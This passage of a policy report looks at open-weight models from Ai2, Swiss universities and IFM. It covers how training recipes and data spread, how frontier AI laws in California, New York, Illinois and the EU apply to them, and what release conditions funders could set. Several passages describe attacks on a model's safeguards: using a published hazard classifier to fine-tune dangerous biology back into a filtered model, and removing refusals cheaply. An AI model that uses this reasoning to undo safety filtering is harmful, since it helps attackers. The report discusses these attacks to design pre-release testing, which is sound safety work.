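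This means companies' own publications undermine their restraint more than anything Ai2 has released. In 2019 OpenAI itself supplied much of the method for copying GPT-2. The K2 Team also drew on company publications, taking the layer sizes of three K2 Horizon models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and its first target for the flagship's batch size (the amount of text processed between updates to the weights) from DeepSeek-V3. It still had to do some experiments of its own, and halved the batch size target after tests on small models. An agreement to withhold weights would work better if its signatories also held back the training methods behind their most dangerous capabilities.

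Recipes also go out of date, though more slowly than weights. When introducing Olmicro in November 2026, Ai2 said language models had changed substantially since EleutherAI released Pythia, a suite of models for research, in 2023. A team that followed the Pythia recipe today would learn nothing about training agents. Methods for cleaning text or keeping a large training run stable probably stay useful longer.

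### How recipes and data spread

Developers of fully open models name their sources, so outsiders can trace some of what they borrowed. IFM used a tool from Ai2 to search its training data for benchmark questions, because training on them would have inflated its scores. The K2 Team reports removing 88,625 documents, most of them because they matched items in two general-knowledge tests. For twelve languages, IFM used FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered web collection from researchers at EPFL, one of the two universities behind Apertus.

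Nvidia, a company, supplied about 7.5 trillion of the roughly 9.4 trillion tokens (80%) that IFM prepared from public datasets for its pretraining mixture. These figures count the text available for mixing, and IFM may not have used all of it. If Ai2, EleutherAI and the Swiss universities had not published any data, IFM would still have had most of this supply.

Companies use nonprofits' data too. Apple trained OpenELM, a family of small models it released in 2024, partly on the Pile and Dolma, Ai2's earlier corpus. Meta had used parts of the Pile to train OPT and its first Llama model. These companies could have collected the text themselves, so the open datasets saved them work but probably did not give them abilities they would otherwise have lacked.

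Download counts also suggest that people want data. An early 2026 copy of IFM's *K2-V2* collection on Hugging Face shows about 55,000 downloads for TxT360, the main pretraining corpus, and fewer than 6,000 for the two K2-V2 models together. The mid-training dataset had about 1,500 downloads and the fine-tuning dataset about 2,900. TxT360 had been available for longer, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the counts suggest that IFM's more advanced training data is spreading much less than its general web text.

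The best-known method from this group of developers is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Ai2 introduced under that name in November 2024 with Tülu 3, a post-training recipe. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that Ai2 trained with the recipe, and one of Ai2's own OLMo 2 models that went through the same kind of training. A good post-training recipe can therefore improve a company's open weights as well as a nonprofit's.

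The name has caught on, but Ai2 was not the only source of the idea. OpenAI had announced o1, a model trained to reason with reinforcement learning, two months before Tülu 3. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, also learned from answers that a program could check, using an algorithm that DeepSeek had published early in 2024. Large companies would probably have used such methods without Ai2, but Ai2 contributed a complete version, with data and code, that much smaller teams could run.

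### What outsiders can learn from open data

The strongest argument for publishing data is that it lets people investigate a model without the developer's help. Ai2 says independent researchers have used its releases to uncover unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of a model's reasoning and the reuse of human-written text. Ai2 chose these examples itself, and they mostly concern ordinary faults, not catastrophic misuse. But outsiders could not have traced these problems to a closed model's training data.

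Open data also helps settle whether a model has really improved. Researchers have found that some models did better on benchmarks after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were spurious. One explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions in earlier training, but outsiders can't confirm this if the developer keeps the training data private. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released a set of reinforcement learning problems that it had checked against the earlier training data, so that other researchers can study the effect of the rewards alone. Regulators who rely on benchmark scores have good reason to want such checks.

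Checkpoints saved during training show when an ability or a fault appears. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares ten checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model with recordings of human brain activity. The researchers chose this model because they knew of no better one under 10 billion parameters with enough published checkpoints. Safety research, such as the study of Olmo 3's refusals, also needs published checkpoints.

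Openness can, however, increase a developer's legal risk. The Pile included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Authors could discover this because EleutherAI had disclosed the Pile's contents, and the discovery contributed to lawsuits against companies that had trained on it. A developer that keeps its training data secret is harder to sue. A safety agreement that rewards transparency would have to offset some of the legal risk that disclosure adds.

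Open data can also weaken the most durable safeguard described earlier, the removal of dangerous text before pretraining. If a developer publishes its unfiltered data together with the classifier that flags hazardous biology, an attacker could run the classifier on the data and fine-tune the filtered model on the documents it flags, without having to search for suitable text.

A developer can avoid this by publishing only the filtered corpus and giving trusted auditors access to the rest. It could treat training methods similarly, since most of the audits described here need the corpus and the checkpoints, whereas IFM's advisor technique mainly makes models more capable. A safety agreement could ask Ai2 or IFM to hold back a few datasets and methods with clear dangerous uses, and let them publish everything else.

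## Do frontier AI laws cover universities, nonprofits and state institutes?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. None of these laws covers any existing model from Ai2, the Swiss universities or IFM, because those models took too little computing power to train. The European Union's AI Act has much lower thresholds and probably already imposes a few duties on all three developers. After a much larger training run, a rich private university might be exempt in New York but have the duties of a large company in California and Illinois, while a state institute might fall outside the New York and Illinois laws altogether.

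### California's two tests

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

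Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model. The report gives the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A model card with this information is enough. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protect employees who raise concerns and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

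Large frontier developers have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and include summaries of their risk assessments in the transparency report. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A nonprofit with less revenue would not have to test its model for dangerous capabilities.

SB 53 fines only large developers, up to $1 million per violation. A small frontier developer that published no transparency report would break the law but face no fine under SB 53. But risk staff at a developer of any size could sue if it punished them for reporting a danger, and a court could award legal fees and order the developer to stop.

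SB 53 has no exemption for universities or nonprofits, and it treats free releases the same as paid ones. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Sending an early copy to outside testers would fit that exception, but publishing weights under Apache 2.0 for anyone to use probably would not.

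The reporting rules fit open models badly. Developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them, that leads to death or injury, but a licence such as Apache 2.0 authorises everyone to copy and change the weights. Developers must also report catastrophic harm from their models within 15 days of discovering it, but the developer of an open model may never discover it.

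SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk avoids the moving baseline described earlier. It disregards dangerous information from a model only if similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. IFM therefore could not discount its model's help with a weapon by pointing out that Kimi K3.1 Pro already gives the same help.

The definitions may change, because California's Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027, with input from academics and the open-source community, among others. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The statute also directs the department to aim the "large" category at "well-resourced frontier developers". That could justify counting an endowment or a state budget as well as revenue, but the department can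 only make recommendations to the legislature.

### New York's exemption and Illinois's silence

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 10^26 and $500 million tests as SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version was tougher, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It classed developers as large if they had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model and banned large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

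Lawmakers dropped all three provisions. The spending test matters most for IFM, because a state-funded institute can spend $100 million on computing without earning anything. Without the release ban, the New York law relies on disclosure, as California's does. A large developer that publishes a dangerous model can still be fined if the release breaks the developer's own safety framework.

Section 1426 (New York State Senate, *Exceptions*, 2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. Columbia and Cornell could use this exemption. Stanford and ETH Zurich could not, even for a joint project with Columbia, because they are outside New York. Ai2 and EleutherAI could not use it either, because they are not universities.

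The words "to the extent" also limit what an exempt university may do. If Columbia sold access to a model, the sales would hardly be academic research. Publishing the weights for free is a harder case, because both researchers and businesses could use them. The statute does not settle whether Columbia would still be exempt once companies relied on the model.

Section 1426 also exempts Empire AI, which provides computing power to New York's research institutions. The New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) defines the consortium as the not-for-profit corporation that builds and manages a state-owned research and computing centre at the University at Buffalo. The exemption names the corporation and the centre but not their members. Empire AI (2025) lists the Flatiron Institute, a private research institute rather than a university, as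 a member. If Flatiron trained a frontier model on the shared machines, it might have to comply with the law even though Columbia, using the same machines, would not.

Illinois has no such exemption. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text, contains the same two tests. Its one small concession to research is that giving access mainly for "researching" a frontier model does not count as deployment. Ai2 could argue that this covers a suite such as Olmicro, made for people who study language models. The argument would be weaker for a general assistant, and Ai2 would have to report incidents either way.

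| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Exemption for universities | None | New York colleges, for academic research | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | Large developers |
| Highest fine for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

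The Illinois fines come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the legislation. All three states require incident reports within 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The New York and Illinois laws may exclude government bodies, because only a "person" can be a frontier developer. Both definitions of "person" list individuals, companies, corporations and associations, and end with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" suggests that everything on the list is nongovernmental. If so, the Illinois law would cover Northwestern, a private university, if it trained a frontier model, but not the University of Illinois, a state university, if it trained an identical one.

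California's law does not define "person". American courts often assume that general words in a statute exclude government bodies unless the legislature clearly included them, so a California court might also exclude them here. The University of California could therefore be exempt even without an academic exemption, while Stanford, which is private, would have to comply.

These laws can apply to developers with no office in the state. New York covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a similar rule in Illinois. California sets no express territorial limit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the three laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can access. On that reading,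 a developer would be covered if it put a frontier model on Hugging Face. Enforcing the law against an institute in Abu Dhabi would be much harder, although California could start with IFM's office in Silicon Valley.

Congress could also replace these laws. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging it to override state legislation on AI.

### The European Union's lower thresholds

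The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" (European Commission guidelines, 2025), meaning the risks specific to the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

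The ordinary duties fall on the model's "provider", usually the organisation that develops the model and releases it under its own name. A provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, and release the model free of charge under a licence that lets people use, modify and share it. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The summary should be little extra work for Ai2 and IFM, which already publish most of their training data.

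Apache 2.0 should qualify as an open-source licence for this purpose. BLOOM's licence and TII's Falcon licence may not, because they forbid certain uses. If so, TII could have more paperwork than IFM because it prohibits some harmful uses.

The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, test the model with up-to-date methods such as adversarial attacks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Protection from theft has little purpose once the weights are public, but the duty to reduce risks could affect the decision to publish. A developer that found a serious danger would probably have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model before publishing the weights, or keep them private.

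A developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. This helps developers that train large models but trail the frontier. It also brings back a moving baseline, because a model that counts as one of the most advanced in 2026 may not in 2028.

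Two provisions protect research. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced by Open Future (2025), also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. This second exclusion ends when a model is publicly released. Article 2(6) might still cover EleutherAI's Pythia, but it is unlikely to cover Apertus, which the canton of Ticino uses for translation, or K2 Horizon, which IFM aims at businesses.

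Most of the EU AI Act's duties start when a provider places a model on the EU market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* quotes the Act's definition of supplying a model, which requires "a commercial activity, whether in return for payment or free of charge". The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it to a public hub. Offering a model as a free download can therefore count, but it is less clear whether a university or charity that does so is acting commercially.

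Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law, nonprofits can count as acting commercially, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply a product and what they intend. Ai2, the Swiss team and IFM release models regularly and want organisations to use them, so the Commission would have a good case against all three. A university that uploaded one model to accompany a paper would have a much better defence. The guidelines are not binding, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

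When several institutions develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For Apertus, that could mean EPFL, ETH Zurich or the Swiss AI Initiative as a whole. BLOOM's provider is harder to identify because the BigScience workshop that developed it is over, but it is most likely Hugging Face. BLOOM is probably a general-purpose model, since its 176 billion weights and 366 billion training tokens come to about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as BLOOM, have until August 2027 to comply.

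The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer without sales can still face a large fine.

### Four developers under four laws

Columbia is included as an example of a private New York university and is not known to have trained a model of comparable size. The EU column is based on the assumptions that a free release counts as commercial supply and that Apache 2.0 qualifies for the open-source exemption.

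| Developer and recent large model | Estimated FLOP | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10^24 | Below the threshold | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Columbia, none known | – | Below the threshold | Nothing, unless it releases a model above about 10^23 |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below the threshold | Copyright policy and training summary |
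| IFM, K2 Horizon 375B | 2.4 × 10^24 | Below the threshold | Copyright policy and training summary |

These estimates leave out the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU counts. Even if IFM had used a 32-billion-parameter model to write all of its roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, that would add only about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and K2 Horizon would still be well below 10^25.

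The Swiss universities could soon cross the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training a 70-billion-parameter model would take that much computing with about 24 trillion tokens, roughly the number IFM used for its 32-billion-parameter K2 Horizon. The Swiss team plans to make Apertus 2.0 the largest model it can train on its own machines, and that model may well exceed 10^25 FLOP. To exceed 10^26, the team would need about sixteen times the computing it used to train the first Apertus 70B.

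Now suppose that each of the four developers trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and published the weights.

| Developer | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Basic duties | Basic duties | Basic duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| Columbia | Duties of a large developer | Exempt for academic research | Duties of a large developer | Systemic-risk duties, unless solely for research |
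| Swiss AI Initiative | Unsettled | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Systemic-risk duties |
| IFM | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Systemic-risk duties |

Only the EU would require all four to test the model for dangerous capabilities, though Columbia could try to rely on the research exclusion. In the three states, Ai2 would mainly have to publish a page or two of basic information, most of which is already in its model cards.

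Such a run is unlikely at most of these institutions. If its cost were scaled up from that of the Olmo 3 base model in proportion to computing power, at $2 per chip-hour, it would come to about $420 million, nearly three times the budget of Ai2's five-year project with the National Science Foundation and Nvidia. IFM is the only one of the four that might find the money soon. But computing prices fall, and Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those could come from universities or state institutes.

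### What counts as revenue, and who is an affiliate

None of the state laws defines "gross revenues". American nonprofits report grants and donations as revenue on their tax returns, so a regulator could reasonably count them. Counting them would make little difference to Ai2, whose five-year project brings in about $30 million a year. It would matter more for a foundation that received a very large gift, because its revenue might exceed $500 million that year and fall back below it the next.

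The laws also don't limit revenue to income from AI. Columbia takes in several billion dollars a year from tuition, grants, patient care and other sources, so it would be a large frontier developer in California and Illinois even if it gave its model away. Ai2, which specialises in AI, would not. ETH Zurich's budget is also well over $500 million a year, but most of it comes from the Swiss federal government, and whether such funding counts as revenue is unsettled.

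The affiliate rule adds together the revenues of all persons under common control. These laws do not define "control", but in company law it usually means the power to direct an organisation, for example by choosing its board. Grants alone would not normally give the Fund for Science and Technology that power over Ai2, so its income would stay out of the calculation. If it could appoint most of Ai2's board, a regulator could add their revenues together. The foundation has $3.1 billion, so it would need a return of about 16% in one year to reach $500 million from investments alone.

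Revenue from the state-owned oil company ADNOC could make IFM a large frontier developer if IFM's university is a person under these laws and the Abu Dhabi government controls it. The government founded the university and owns ADNOC, whose revenue is far above $500 million. An affiliate is "a person" under common control with the developer, and the definition does not require the controller to be a person as well.

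But if the university is a government body, it may not count as a person under the New York and Illinois laws, and IFM would then have no duties under them. IFM could therefore have either the heaviest duties or none, depending on how a court reads the definition of "person". The laws might reach IFM more easily if its Silicon Valley office is a separate American company, since a company clearly counts as a person. But that company would need to have trained the model, or at least initiated the training.

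The Swiss universities' federal status probably puts them outside the New York and Illinois laws. If California treated them as persons, it would have to decide whether Swisscom, in which the Swiss state holds a majority, is their affiliate. Swisscom's revenue is well above $500 million, but the universities run their own affairs, and sharing an owner with Swisscom does not prove that anyone directs both.

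### Improving someone else's model

The laws mostly don't cover universities and institutes that improve a company's model instead of training their own. On the most natural reading of the California and New York laws, a frontier developer must itself have used enough computing to meet the 10^26 test. A university that fine-tuned a company's frontier model with a small fraction of that amount would then have no duties under these laws, even if it made the model much better at finding software vulnerabilities.

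It is unclear whether the law covers developers that fine-tune or retrain a frontier model, because its definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with later changes. Cooley advises companies that do this work to check whether they are covered, and universities would be wise to do the same.

The EU treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the limit as a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This limit is more compute than IFM used to train the K2 Horizon flagship. Most fine-tuning would stay far below it, as would an attempt to remove a model's refusals.

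Companies that distribute a university's model also have few duties under the state laws, which apply to whoever trained it. If Columbia trained a frontier model under New York's exemption and a cloud company then offered it to customers, it is possible that neither would have to publish a transparency report. The cloud company would count as a frontier developer only if it had initiated the training, for example by commissioning the model.

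### Whether noncommercial developers should be exempt

According to SB 53's findings, the legislature wanted to track serious risks while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need further legislation.

The cost argument for exemptions is weak at 10^26, because a developer that can pay $420 million for a training run can write a transparency report and could probably afford a safety team and an auditor too. The argument is stronger at the EU's threshold of 10^25, where a run costs about $21 million on the same assumptions and specialist tests for biological or cyber risks could take up a noticeable share of the budget. The Swiss team therefore benefits from the chance to show the Commission that a model trails the frontier, provided the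 Commission decides quickly.

Exemptions also protect research freedom, but the computing thresholds already protect nearly all academic research that involves training models with dangerous knowledge. Scientists sometimes need to train such models to test safeguards, as EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute did in their filtering experiments. Each of those models took only about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's lower threshold. New York's exemption matters only to a university training on the scale of the largest companies, and the duties it removes concern disclosure and safety planning, not permission to do the research.

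The case against exemptions is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's income. If Ai2 and OpenAI trained equally capable models with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, an attacker could do as much harm with either. Ai2 would probably publish the weights, so testing before release would matter more for its model than for one OpenAI kept on its own servers. Yet the three state laws require this testing only of OpenAI.

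Revenue helps lawmakers identify developers that can afford heavier duties, but it is a poor measure of what a grant-funded or state-funded developer can afford. New York's original spending test was better because it would have covered any institute that could pay for a frontier model, whatever the source of the money. California could adopt a similar test after its yearly review. In New York and Illinois, a spending test would still miss some state institutes unless lawmakers also changed the definition of "person".

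## Can funders and computing centres set conditions on release?

California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, which most noncommercial developers lack. But noncommercial developers all depend on others for money or chips, and those providers could require safety tests before a developer publishes a model's weights. The main American, European and Swiss programmes that support open models currently expect recipients to publish their work, and none appears to require tests for dangerous capabilities first.

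### Ai2's change of backers

Ai2 relied mainly on Paul Allen's fortune until August 2025, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded it $152 million. The money funds a five-year project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), to build open models for scientists. NSF promised $75 million. Nvidia is providing its $77 million share in kind, as B300 servers and the software to run them. GeekWire reported that most of the funding would go on computing power. Ai2 expected the first major model about 18 months into the project, around February 2027.

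Cirrascale Cloud Services manages the new cluster, which came online near Austin, Texas, in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that experiments can account for 82% of a training effort, leaving 18% for the final model. If that share applied to Olmo 3 Think 32B, whose final training took about $2.75 million of chip time, the whole effort would have cost about $15 million. Ai2 therefore depends on its backers for much more computing than the cost of training the final model suggests.

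Meanwhile, unnamed sources told GeekWire that Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing the institute's general annual funding with money for individual proposals. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies. Board chair Bill Hilf's public comments about the cost of large models are consistent with the anonymous accounts.

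Ali Farhadi left as Ai2's chief executive in March 2026, after he and Hilf discussed the move for about six months. Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models and that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded. Farhadi soon joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, as did Ai2's chief operating officer and two of its research leaders. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive and said open models "remain fundamental" to its work.

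If GeekWire's sources are right, a change in how one foundation awards its money helped drive away the people who built Ai2's large models, though nobody is reported to have ordered Ai2 to stop building them. Microsoft's much larger computing budget was also a strong attraction. Nathan Lambert, who worked on training the Olmo models and left later in 2026, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he never got another big post-training project going after Olmo 3. He also described a wider struggle among scientists to find support for work in the public interest.

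Allen's estate can also influence Ai2 through its board, without changing a grant. According to GeekWire, the board in 2025 included Jody Allen of the Paul G. Allen Trust, and Hilf used to run Paul Allen's company Vulcan. Board members could ask for safety tests before a release without needing other funders to agree.

Ai2 has also found new donors. In November 2026 Google gave it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to develop NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into a tool for projecting the climate five to 50 years ahead. This is much less than the OMAI award. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Ai2 plans to release the training code.

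### What funders ask for now

NSF describes the OMAI project's product as "a fully open suite of advanced AI models" and links the award to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which promotes American open models. If Ai2 withheld a model's weights because its tests showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, Ai2 would fail to deliver part of what NSF is paying for.

The OMAI award is a cooperative agreement, a type of grant in which the agency stays closely involved in the work. NSF's *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-2 (Mid-scale RI-2)* (2023) requires applicants to provide an environmental checklist, a plan for training students and a plan for controlling risks to the budget and schedule. Recipients must also use American-made iron, steel and manufactured products unless they get a waiver. The public descriptions of the award mention no safety test before release,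 though the signed agreement may contain further terms. Since NSF can already set conditions on a project's materials, it could also require recipients to report what their models can do.

NSF pays the award in stages, which gives it some leverage. A copy of NSF's award record, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, shows that it had committed $18.1 million of the $75 million. NSF could try to negotiate a safety condition before committing the other $56.9 million. But its leverage will shrink as the project nears its end in July 2030, because this programme does not fund renewals.

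The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives American researchers computer time, data and model access from public agencies and companies. Applicants propose open research and agree to each provider's rules on use. The task force that designed NAIRR recommended checking proposals for their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Such checks might stop a project that mistreats people's data, but they would not show whether a published model could help an attacker.

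European programmes also favour publication, but some are more flexible. In 2024 EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, helped run a competition that gave four start-ups a total of 8 million hours of computer time. The organisers expected the winners either to release their models under an open-source licence for noncommercial use or to publish their research findings. A winner that discovered a serious danger could therefore have kept its weights private and published a paper. An American grant could offer the same choice.

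In Switzerland, the computing centre is too close to the developer to check it independently. CSCS, which runs the Alps supercomputer, is part of ETH Zurich, one of the two universities that build Apertus. The Swiss AI Initiative began in December 2023 with a promise of more than 10 million chip-hours on Alps and a commitment to open models. CSCS could still refuse computer time or ask for tests, but a condition from the federal government, which funds both universities, would carry more weight.

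EleutherAI depended on donated chips for its large models. Google's TPU Research Cloud, a programme that lends Google's own AI chips to researchers, supplied the computing for GPT-J, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied it for GPT-NeoX-20B. Google asks participants to share their research publicly and to follow its AI Principles. The principles are the closest thing to a general safety condition in any of these programmes, but they are broad and include no test that a model must pass. Google can also change them without anyone else's agreement, and in February 2025 it removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

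Companies that donate chips have commercial reasons to prefer release. People who download an open model need hardware to run it, so CoreWeave may gain customers and Nvidia may sell more chips, while neither gains much from a model that a university doesn't release.

The Abu Dhabi developers, TII and IFM, depend on the state rather than a grant programme, so the emirate could impose a testing rule on both. Outside funders have little influence over either institute, but both need advanced chips that American companies sell under export licences.

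### The precedent in hazardous biology

American funders already use grant conditions to control dangerous research. The oldest such rules, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA, date from 1976. An institution that takes any NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply the guidelines to all its research of that kind, including projects that a company or charity pays for. A local biosafety committee reviews the experiments, and NIH can suspend or end funding if the institution breaks the rules.

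In May 2024, the White House published a stricter policy for federally funded research on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. A researcher first checks whether a project involves a listed agent and might have certain results, such as making a virus spread more easily or resist treatment. A committee at the institution reviews that judgement, and the funding agency must approve a plan for reducing the risks. Work that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen also needs a review by the agency's parent department, which can turn it down.

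President Trump ordered a replacement for this policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, and told agencies to stop funding dangerous experiments of this kind until the replacement was in place. His order also strengthened the sanction. Under the new terms for life-science grants, a recipient that broke the rules was to face losing federal life-science funding for up to five years, and the government would treat a researcher's violation as the employer's too. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise their laboratories.

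The main gap in funders' conditions is privately funded work. In 2022 researchers at Boston University gave the original strain of the coronavirus the spike protein of the Omicron variant, and the hybrid killed eight out of ten infected mice. An official at the NIH institute that funded the laboratory said the team should have told the agency first. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to tell the agency. Its own biosafety committee and the city's health authority had approved the work, but the university and the institute disagreed about whether a federal review applied.

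In another case, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they ordered by mail. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work, which cost about $100,000. American grant rules did not apply because the laboratory was in Canada and the money was private. Cheap research is hard to control through funding because many people can pay for it.

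Some AI models fall into a similar gap. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The Fund for Science and Technology now supports open AI models for biological design at the Allen Institute, a bioscience institute separate from Ai2, according to the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*. The project has health and environmental aims. If the fund wanted to test a release condition, models built for biology would be more useful to start with than Olmo.

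### A workable release condition

The table compares the biology rules with a condition that NSF, a foundation or a computing centre could write into its awards. The figures in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| | Hazardous pathogen research | Open AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed agent and a risky type of experiment | More than 10^24 FLOP, including the base model's training, or training aimed at biology or hacking |
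| First check | The researcher and the institution's committee | The developer's own tests |
| Outside review | The funding agency, sometimes its department | A government testing institute, within 30 days |
| Cost | Falls on the institution and the agency | About 2% of the award |
| Sanction | Up to five years without federal life-science funding | Loss of later payments, computer time and eligibility |

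A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover Olmo 3 32B, Apertus 70B and the K2 Horizon flagship, but not the small models in EleutherAI's filtering experiments. The compute used to train the base model has to count towards the threshold, because otherwise a grant recipient could improve Kimi K3.1 Pro with a short training run without reaching it. The subject-matter trigger is for smaller models, such as those for designing proteins. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, similarly set thresholds of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

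The outside evaluator should not depend on the project's success. Ai2's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science* mentions scientific and technical advisory boards, which could comment on a release plan, but their task is to support the project. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, would be more independent. The UK AI Security Institute could do the work for British or European funders. If the evaluator had not reported within 30 days, the developer could go ahead with the release, so that a backlog would not block it indefinitely.

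The test should cover what an attacker could do with the model after altering it, because refusals are easy to remove. The computing for such a test is cheap. The largest attack in EleutherAI's filtering study used 300 million tokens, and repeating it on a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^6), or 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its theoretical speed could do that in roughly 40 hours, which would cost about $80 at $2 an hour.

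The specialists needed for testing cost far more than the chips. An allowance of 2% of the OMAI award would come to about $3 million over five years, or $300,000 for each of ten large releases. That should pay for biologists and security experts to examine a model's answers, but perhaps not for a trial of whether the model helps novices in a laboratory. The funder would have to add this money to the award, because if it came out of the research budget, the developer would have a reason to do as little testing as possible.

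Timing the review is harder for fully open models, because their developers also release checkpoints from training, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. The review would have to come before the release of any checkpoint above the threshold. A funder can punish a developer that publishes too early by cutting off later payments, but nobody can retrieve the weights. A computing centre could keep large checkpoints on its own machines until the review ends. This would prevent accidental releases better than deliberate leaks, because researchers need access to the checkpoints and a 32-billion-parameter model fits in a file of about 64 gigabytes.

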